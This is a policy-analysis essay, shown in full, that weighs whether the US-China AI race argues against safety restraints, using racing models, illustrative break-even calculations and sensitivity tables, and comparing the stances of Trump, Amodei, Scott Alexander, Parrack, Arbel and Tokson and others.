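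The model partly supports the objection, since a rule that shrank the American lead could make the end of the race more dangerous. But the model also supports the reply from Rendall and colleagues, because the leader becomes safer only by using its lead to go more slowly than it could.

The enmity result counts against the objection. When everyone knows every team's capability, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. A politician who persuades each country that the other's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe strengthens premise 4 by raising g, but also raises the racing risk on the other side of the comparison.

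The result for the number of teams also matters within the US, where several companies are racing each other. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests encouraging teams to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. The US government can limit this part of the race without China's agreement. As Amodei told ChinaTalk, a single law can bind all the American companies, but no authority can bind both the US and China in the same way.

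### Later models of the race

*To regulate or not* (2019) also assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive, but in its basic version the developer that skips precautions bears the risk. That assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI nobody can control.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the objection into a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by a number ψ that measures the rivalry:

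security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

In this formula, a country always becomes less secure if it pauses while its rival keeps going. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so its assumptions guarantee this result. The paper still concludes that both countries end up with less safety than would be best for the world.

When a model includes the risk of a disaster that would hurt all the competitors, racing is no longer always the best choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies always race if the risk is low and always pace themselves if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

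The two models give different results on secrecy. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because they can't see that a rival is close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hiding new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain. In the first model, each team chooses once. In the second, companies keep adjusting their speed, so each company needs to see whether the other has sped up. The second model is a better guide to an agreement meant to last for years. Armstrong and colleagues themselves accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

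Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let each of two countries race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They find four possible situations:

- Both countries pause, because each thinks losing control would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
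- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses and the country behind races.

The last situation counts most against the objection. China keeps going, as premise 2 predicts, but the US still does better by pausing because it fears losing control and is likely to win anyway. This requires a comfortable lead, though, which the US would no longer have if it paused for long enough.

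These results depend on what governments believe about the danger, whether or not they are right. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments about AI risk weren't strong enough to make two superpowers stop, and that people who wanted a pause should focus on finding better evidence. Convincing evidence might achieve more than an appeal to trust, because it would change what each country wanted to do.

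Sharing the prize could help too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds to the Armstrong model a promise that the winner will give part of its gains to good causes. If competitors with an enmity of 1 pledged half the prize to causes they regarded as only 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity would fall to 0.625. A leader that was 0.3 ahead could then choose a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. Countries could similarly promise to share the benefits of AI, but the paper warns that a winning company might become powerful enough to escape its promise. A country with a decisive advantage could escape its promise more easily.

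### Spending the lead

In the same 2025 interview, Amodei said that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own AI safe and still be 18 months ahead. A lead can therefore be a reason for restraint, even though restraint shortens it. Amodei wanted export controls to enlarge the lead first, but he said the plan might be futile.

For most of 2026, the American lead in models was seven to nine months, much smaller than in this example. Using a quarter of that lead, as in the example, would allow about two months of extra safety work. Using six months of it would leave the US one to three months ahead, or more if the slowdown also delayed China by giving it less to copy.

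Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a more extreme version, which Scott Alexander calls a surgical pause. If the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West could pause for 1.9999 years and still finish first. The pause should start just before the dangerous stage, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. The leading company could even do this alone.

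As Alexander says, perhaps nobody will know how large the lead is or when the dangerous stage is about to begin. If the best estimate of the lead is eight months, but any figure from four to 12 is equally likely, a four-month pause would be safe. A six-month pause would have a 25% chance of losing the lead, and a pause of almost eight months would have about a 50% chance. A pause could also start too late, after the accident it was meant to prevent.

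A pause that used almost the whole lead would also make sense only if finishing a day early were enough to gain the advantage. If the leader first had to spend months deploying its AI, it would need to keep those months in reserve. It would also need some lead to stay careful until the end, since in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader's safety falls to zero as its lead disappears.

The chips that American companies stockpiled during a pause could restore some of their lead, but they could also make AI improve in one large jump when the pause ended. Alexander calls this a compute overhang and thinks gradual progress is safer, because developers can find and fix problems while their systems are still fairly simple. Anyone who counts on the stockpile to restore the lead has to plan for the jump too, perhaps by lifting the limits in stages.

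### Views that do not fit together

Some opponents of restraint say both that the US is far ahead and that it must not slow down at all. But a larger lead would let the US give more time to safety before China caught up. If China is almost level, the US could lose first place by slowing down, but racing is also most dangerous then in the Armstrong and Roussel models, and the US might race and lose anyway. It's consistent to want to save a large lead for safety work later, but that implies the US should slow down eventually.

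In his Astral Codex Ten article on AI safety and the race with China, Scott Alexander criticises people, such as David Sacks, who oppose safety rules because of China but want to sell China advanced chips. He argues that the chip sales would shrink the US lead far more than the rules would.

The main defence of chip sales is that they keep China dependent. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider gave Nvidia's version, that every chip America doesn't sell creates demand for Huawei. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to come between 2026 and 2030, so on his timetable, selling chips would help China during that period.

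Someone who expects a much longer contest can reasonably disagree with Alexander about chip sales. Beijing's decision to hold off buying H200s suggests that China thought American chips would hurt its own chipmakers, as Nvidia's argument implies, but also that it won't let itself become dependent on them, as Alexander replies. Defending chip sales on the grounds that the contest will last for decades weakens the case against safety testing, because a few days or weeks of tests can hardly decide a contest that long.

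Alexander reports two other defences. One is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to be more efficient. He answers that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can, and that the argument's proponents don't conclude that strict safety rules would make American companies more efficient. The other is that too large an American lead would frighten China into working harder on its own chips. If so, a safety rule that slightly reduced the lead should also be welcome.

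A supporter of chip sales could still argue that the sales bring in money and influence, while a safety rule brings in neither. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it accepts that some of the lead is worth trading for something else. They would then have to explain why extra safety isn't worth a much smaller part of the lead.

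## Which premises decide the matter for which restraint

Putting numbers into the break-even condition shows which premises matter most for each kind of restraint. The condition compares the expected harm from restraint, q × d × g, with its benefit, r. Here q is the fall in the chance that the US is ahead, d is the chance that a lead is decisive, g is the relative harm of Chinese leadership, and r is the fall in the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the inputs below are illustrative.

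### The restraints in numbers

Both examples here use d = 0.3 and g = 0.5. If a six-month halt makes a US lead 20 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 points. Testing rules that make a US lead 0.5 points less likely (q = 0.005) are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 points.

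These two values of q fit a simple rule that each month of lost lead lowers the chance of being ahead by about 3.3 percentage points. Losing six months lowers it by 20 points, and losing the three to six days that testing rules might take lowers it by about half a point. The rule is crude and probably overstates the effect of small measures, because with a lead of seven to nine months, losing a few days would matter only if the race became extremely close.

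Halving research compute for a year would lose three to four months, which by the same rule gives a q of about 0.12. A two-year halt would probably lose the whole lead, and the table uses an assumed q of 0.7 for that case.

The effect of a six-month delay in releasing models is harder to estimate. If copying American models advances China by 6.5 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the public lead stays the same and q is zero. If copying advances China by half as much, the US loses 2.75 months of its lead and q is about 0.09. If copying doesn't advance China at all, the US loses all six months and q is 0.2.

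Those figures are for public models, and delaying release doesn't shrink the lead in unreleased ones. Which lead matters depends on why being ahead would be decisive. If the reason is recursive self-improvement, the unreleased lead matters, because a company can use its best model for research without releasing it. So people who fear a Chinese lead because of self-improvement have the least reason to oppose delayed release, provided American companies can keep their models from being stolen. People who worry about market share have more reason to oppose it.

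When China loses more than the US, q is negative. At q = −0.05, delay brings a gain of 0.75 points, so it would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for safety. *America First* makes a similar case for pacing, but calls it speculation.

Estimating the benefits also requires assumptions. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, and each month by which the US slows the frontier removes 3% of that risk, or 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, 18 months would remove about half the risk, which is one reading of Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" it. A two-year halt by the US alone would slow the frontier by only about ten months, because China would reach it by then and keep advancing. Testing rules and delayed release work mainly by catching problems before release, so suppose instead that testing rules remove 5% of the risk and delayed release removes 10%.

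| Restraint | q | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure rules | 0.005 | 0.075 points | 0.5 points |
| Six-month delay in release | 0 | 0 | 1 point |
| Research compute halved for a year | 0.12 | 1.8 points | 1 point |
| Six-month halt | 0.20 | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Two-year halt | 0.70 | 10.5 points | 3 points |

With these inputs, testing rules and delayed release are worthwhile and the other three restraints aren't. The cap and the six-month halt fail by about the same margin. For both, each month of slowing loses 0.5 points and gains 0.3, so a shorter halt would be less harmful but still not worthwhile. Both would become worthwhile if d × g fell from 0.15 to below 0.09.

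### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies each input over a reasonable range. The range for d is 0.05 to 0.8. The low end fits the view of Arbel and Tokson, who think any advantage would be temporary, and the high end fits that of Aschenbrenner, who writes in Situational Awareness that superintelligence will be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The range for g is 0.1 to 1, and the range for the total risk of catastrophe is 2% to 30%. The range for q differs by measure. Each cell gives the value at which the verdict changes, or "no change" if that value lies outside the range.

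| Restraint | Range of q | q | d | g | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | 0.001 to 0.03 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Delayed release | −0.05 to 0.20 | Above 0.07 | No change | No change | No change |
| Research cap | 0.02 to 0.25 | Below 0.07 | Below 0.18 | Below 0.29 | Above 17% |
| Six-month halt | 0.10 to 0.50 | Below 0.12 | Below 0.18 | Below 0.30 | Above 17% |
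| Two-year halt | 0.40 to 0.90 | No change | Below 0.09 | Below 0.14 | No change |

Premise 1 settles the argument about testing rules because q limits the harm they could do by helping China. Even if being ahead were certain to be decisive and Chinese dominance were as bad as a catastrophe, rules with a q of 0.005 could do no more harm than adding half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects the rules to reduce that risk by more than half a point doesn't need a view on nuclear deterrence or the Communist Party. Rules that removed no risk would still waste money, but for reasons unrelated to China.

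Premises 1 and 2, which concern whether China would gain on the US, decide the matter for delayed release. If q is zero, d and g make no difference. If q is negative, a higher d or g strengthens the case for delay, because delay would then protect a lead that matters more.

Premises 1 and 2 can also settle the argument about research caps, but only if the US has as much slack as Parrack thinks. If American developers could give up half their research compute and still outpace China, q might be as low as 0.02, and the loss from the cap would be 0.3 points. If China could pool its chips or close the gap by copying, q would be much higher, and the answer would also depend on premises 3 and 4. Much the same applies to a six-month halt, though q has less room to fall.

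If the US alone halted for two years, China would very probably catch up, so there is little to dispute in premises 1 and 2. Unless one puts the total risk above 35%, which is outside the table's range, the halt makes sense only if falling behind would do little harm, either because a lead isn't decisive or because Chinese leadership would be much less bad than a catastrophe.

A halt that bound both countries would be very different. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China would cheat and get ahead without the US finding out in time, and that two years of mutual restraint would halve a 10% risk. The expected harm is 0.75 points and the expected benefit is 5. The agreement would be worthwhile unless the chance of China cheating its way into the lead exceeded one in three.

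### Pessimistic and linked inputs

Someone who is pessimistic about both premises 3 and 4 might set d at 0.8 and g at 1. Testing rules would then do 0.4 points of harm, which is still less than their benefit, but a small error in q could reverse that result. Rules that shortened the US lead by more than about six days would do more harm than good, as would a release delay that shortened it by more than about 11 days. A pessimist therefore has even more reason to measure how much each rule shortens the lead. If Alexander's estimate of that loss were also ten times too low, the testing rules would do more harm than good.

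Pessimism about Chinese safety practices has a smaller effect. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percentage points higher with China ahead, the risk added by making a Chinese lead more likely would be 5 points instead of 3 for a six-month halt, and 0.125 instead of 0.075 for testing rules.

Links between the inputs can change a verdict even when their averages stay the same. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that d is 0.55 if progress is fast and 0.05 if it is slow. The average is still 0.3. If a six-month halt has the same q in both cases, it costs 3 points as before. The result is very different if q also depends on the speed of progress:

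| Six-month halt | q if progress is fast | q if progress is slow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same loss either way | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 points |
| Halt costs more when progress is fast | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4.9 points |
| Halt costs more when progress is slow | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.1 points |

Both patterns are plausible. A month's lead represents more progress when AI is improving itself quickly, which favours the second row. But the AI Futures Project expects China to be short of advanced chips if this fast phase comes in 2027 or 2028, and much stronger if it comes in the 2030s. That favours the third row, in which the halt becomes worthwhile.

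Testing rules still pass under this kind of dependence, losing at most about 0.12 points under the second pattern. A two-year halt fails either way, losing between 8 and 13 points with q at 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other. For delayed release, an average q of zero doesn't quite show that the loss is zero. If delay lost ground when progress was fast and gained it when progress was slow, the losses would come when they mattered most. But the unreleased lead probably counts for more in a fast phase, and delay doesn't reduce that lead.

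### Where the main parties stand

| Party | Premise 1: restraint cuts the lead | Premise 2: China uses the gap | Premise 3: a lead is decisive | Premise 4: Chinese leadership is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Accepts, except for some guardrails | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Amodei | Rejects for coordinated pacing, accepts for a halt | Accepts | Thinks it too likely to ignore | Accepts for a halt |
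| Scott Alexander | Rejects for testing rules | Accepts, with China as a fast follower | Accepts for superintelligence | Thinks testing is worth its small cost |
| Parrack (Forethought) | Rejects for pacing | Accepts | Thinks compute matters more than a few months | Takes the safety case as given |
| ChinaTalk | Rejects for delay, partly accepts for caps | Expects China to slow too | Not needed | Not needed |
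| Arbel and Tokson | Think racing also speeds up rivals | Think racing provokes rivals | Reject | Reject |
| Advocates of a mutual halt | Accept for a halt by the US alone | Accept for a halt by the US alone | Reject if nobody can control the AI | Reject |

Trump gave a nearly complete version of the argument in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, and America would then be at "an unbelievable disadvantage". But he also said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the US in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He thereby conceded that some rules would set the US back too little to matter. His Treasury secretary gave good grounds for this concession by saying China was "trailing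 substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

The administration is less consistent about racing risk. In September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax", which would put r close to zero. By November he was calling the risks manageable. AsiaOne reports that he has also argued that winning would help the US deal with them. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, makes the comparison that premise 4 requires, but doesn't estimate either risk. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

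Amodei accepts the China objection to a halt, but denies that coordinated pacing would set the US back enough for the objection to apply. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing could avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His view of pacing depends on his other proposals, since he also wants Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

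Alexander accepts more of the argument than his conclusion suggests. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant "to let it fall into the hands of dictators". He defends testing rules because he thinks they cost almost nothing and might help the US. For instance, a visible American commitment to safety might strengthen people in China who want their government to take it seriously. He also expects the China objection to matter if much stricter rules arrive in the 2030s, after China has solved its chip shortage.

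Parrack assumes that pacing is "a good idea on safety grounds" and asks only whether the US can do it without losing too much of its lead. If the US would lose almost none of its lead, that assumption matters little. If China closes the gap faster than Parrack expects, the case for pacing needs an estimate of r, which Parrack doesn't supply. ChinaTalk also considers only what would happen to the lead, so readers could accept its findings whether or not they fear China taking the lead.

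Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for Lawfare, say a lead in AI "is not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry". They think governments should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, as they do for drugs or cars. They accept that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, but say that building it before anyone can align it would be reckless, whoever did it first. So they reject premise 3 for ordinary AI and premise 4 for superintelligence.

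Advocates of a mutual halt, such as Yudkowsky and Krueger, agree with Trump about a halt by the US alone. But they think an agreement could remove the gap that premise 2 describes, and that everyone could lose the race. Krueger also doubts that premise 2 describes Beijing accurately. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating" than the US has.

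Alexander challenges opponents to name someone who wants a unilateral pause. Three members of Congress may qualify. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", and the quoted lines include no condition about China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to freeze new American data centres above 20 megawatts indefinitely. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, objects in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026) that such a moratorium "pauses American AI" and leaves China's alone.

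Premise 1 is much stronger against that bill than against testing rules, because a freeze would shrink the compute lead that Parrack's case for pacing depends on. Leamer says Chinese data-centre capacity will nearly double by 2030. If Chinese AI compute also doubled while American compute stood still, a ninefold American advantage would fall to 4.5-fold, which is equivalent to a lead of 3.25 to 7.2 months. The loss would be far larger compared with an America that kept building. But Leamer's figures are for power, and China would still need chips to fill its data centres.

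People can support the same policy while disagreeing widely about the premises. Amodei supports pacing, as do Arbel and Tokson in Lawfare, but Amodei thinks a Chinese lead could be disastrous, while Arbel and Tokson think any lead would be temporary. If Chinese models caught up next year, Amodei would have a strong reason to speed up again, and Arbel and Tokson would have very little. Trump and Alexander could both accept a testing law because it left America in first place, and Alexander also because he thinks the danger is real. If the law turned out to shorten the US lead by two months, they would probably disagree about it.

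### What observation could settle

Premise 1 is the easiest to test. If copying narrows the gap between US and Chinese models by about 6.5 months and the new defences against it hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months during 2027. Tighter chip controls could also widen it, but comparing results in mathematics and programming might separate the two causes, because hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical ability from copying better than its programming ability. If Chinese models fall behind faster in mathematics, on tests hard enough to show a difference, copying probably mattered a lot, whereas a shortage of chips is the more likely cause if they fall behind equally in both. Companies will also learn what testing rules cost by complying with them.

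There is some public evidence about Beijing's side of premise 2. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the two governments announced their dialogue on AI, the White House said it would meet by November. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This has some support in the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. If China refused to let anyone test even a small verification scheme, that would be evidence for premise 2, while a successful trial would be evidence against it.

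China's response to a long American slowdown is much harder to observe unless one happens. A short release delay could show how much Chinese developers depend on new American models, but it would provide little evidence about whether Beijing would pool the country's chips once China had a realistic chance of taking the lead.

For premise 3, researchers can measure whether AI's contribution to its own development is close to the point where progress compounds. A year or two of data on research productivity and Chinese capability could change estimates of d substantially. The last step, from a large gap in capability to power over a nuclear-armed rival, would remain a matter of judgement, because nobody can test it safely and each military has reasons to hide how well its deterrent would survive.

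Premise 4 depends most on judgement. Outsiders can check whether Chinese developers publish more safety results, and the evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic may show whether its alignment work is keeping up with its models. This evidence helps estimate c and r, but more tests can't settle how long an AI-enabled dictatorship would last or how much weight future generations deserve. A government considering a two-year halt would therefore have to decide before the most important inputs are settled, while one considering a testing law could pass it, measure its cost within a year and amend it.
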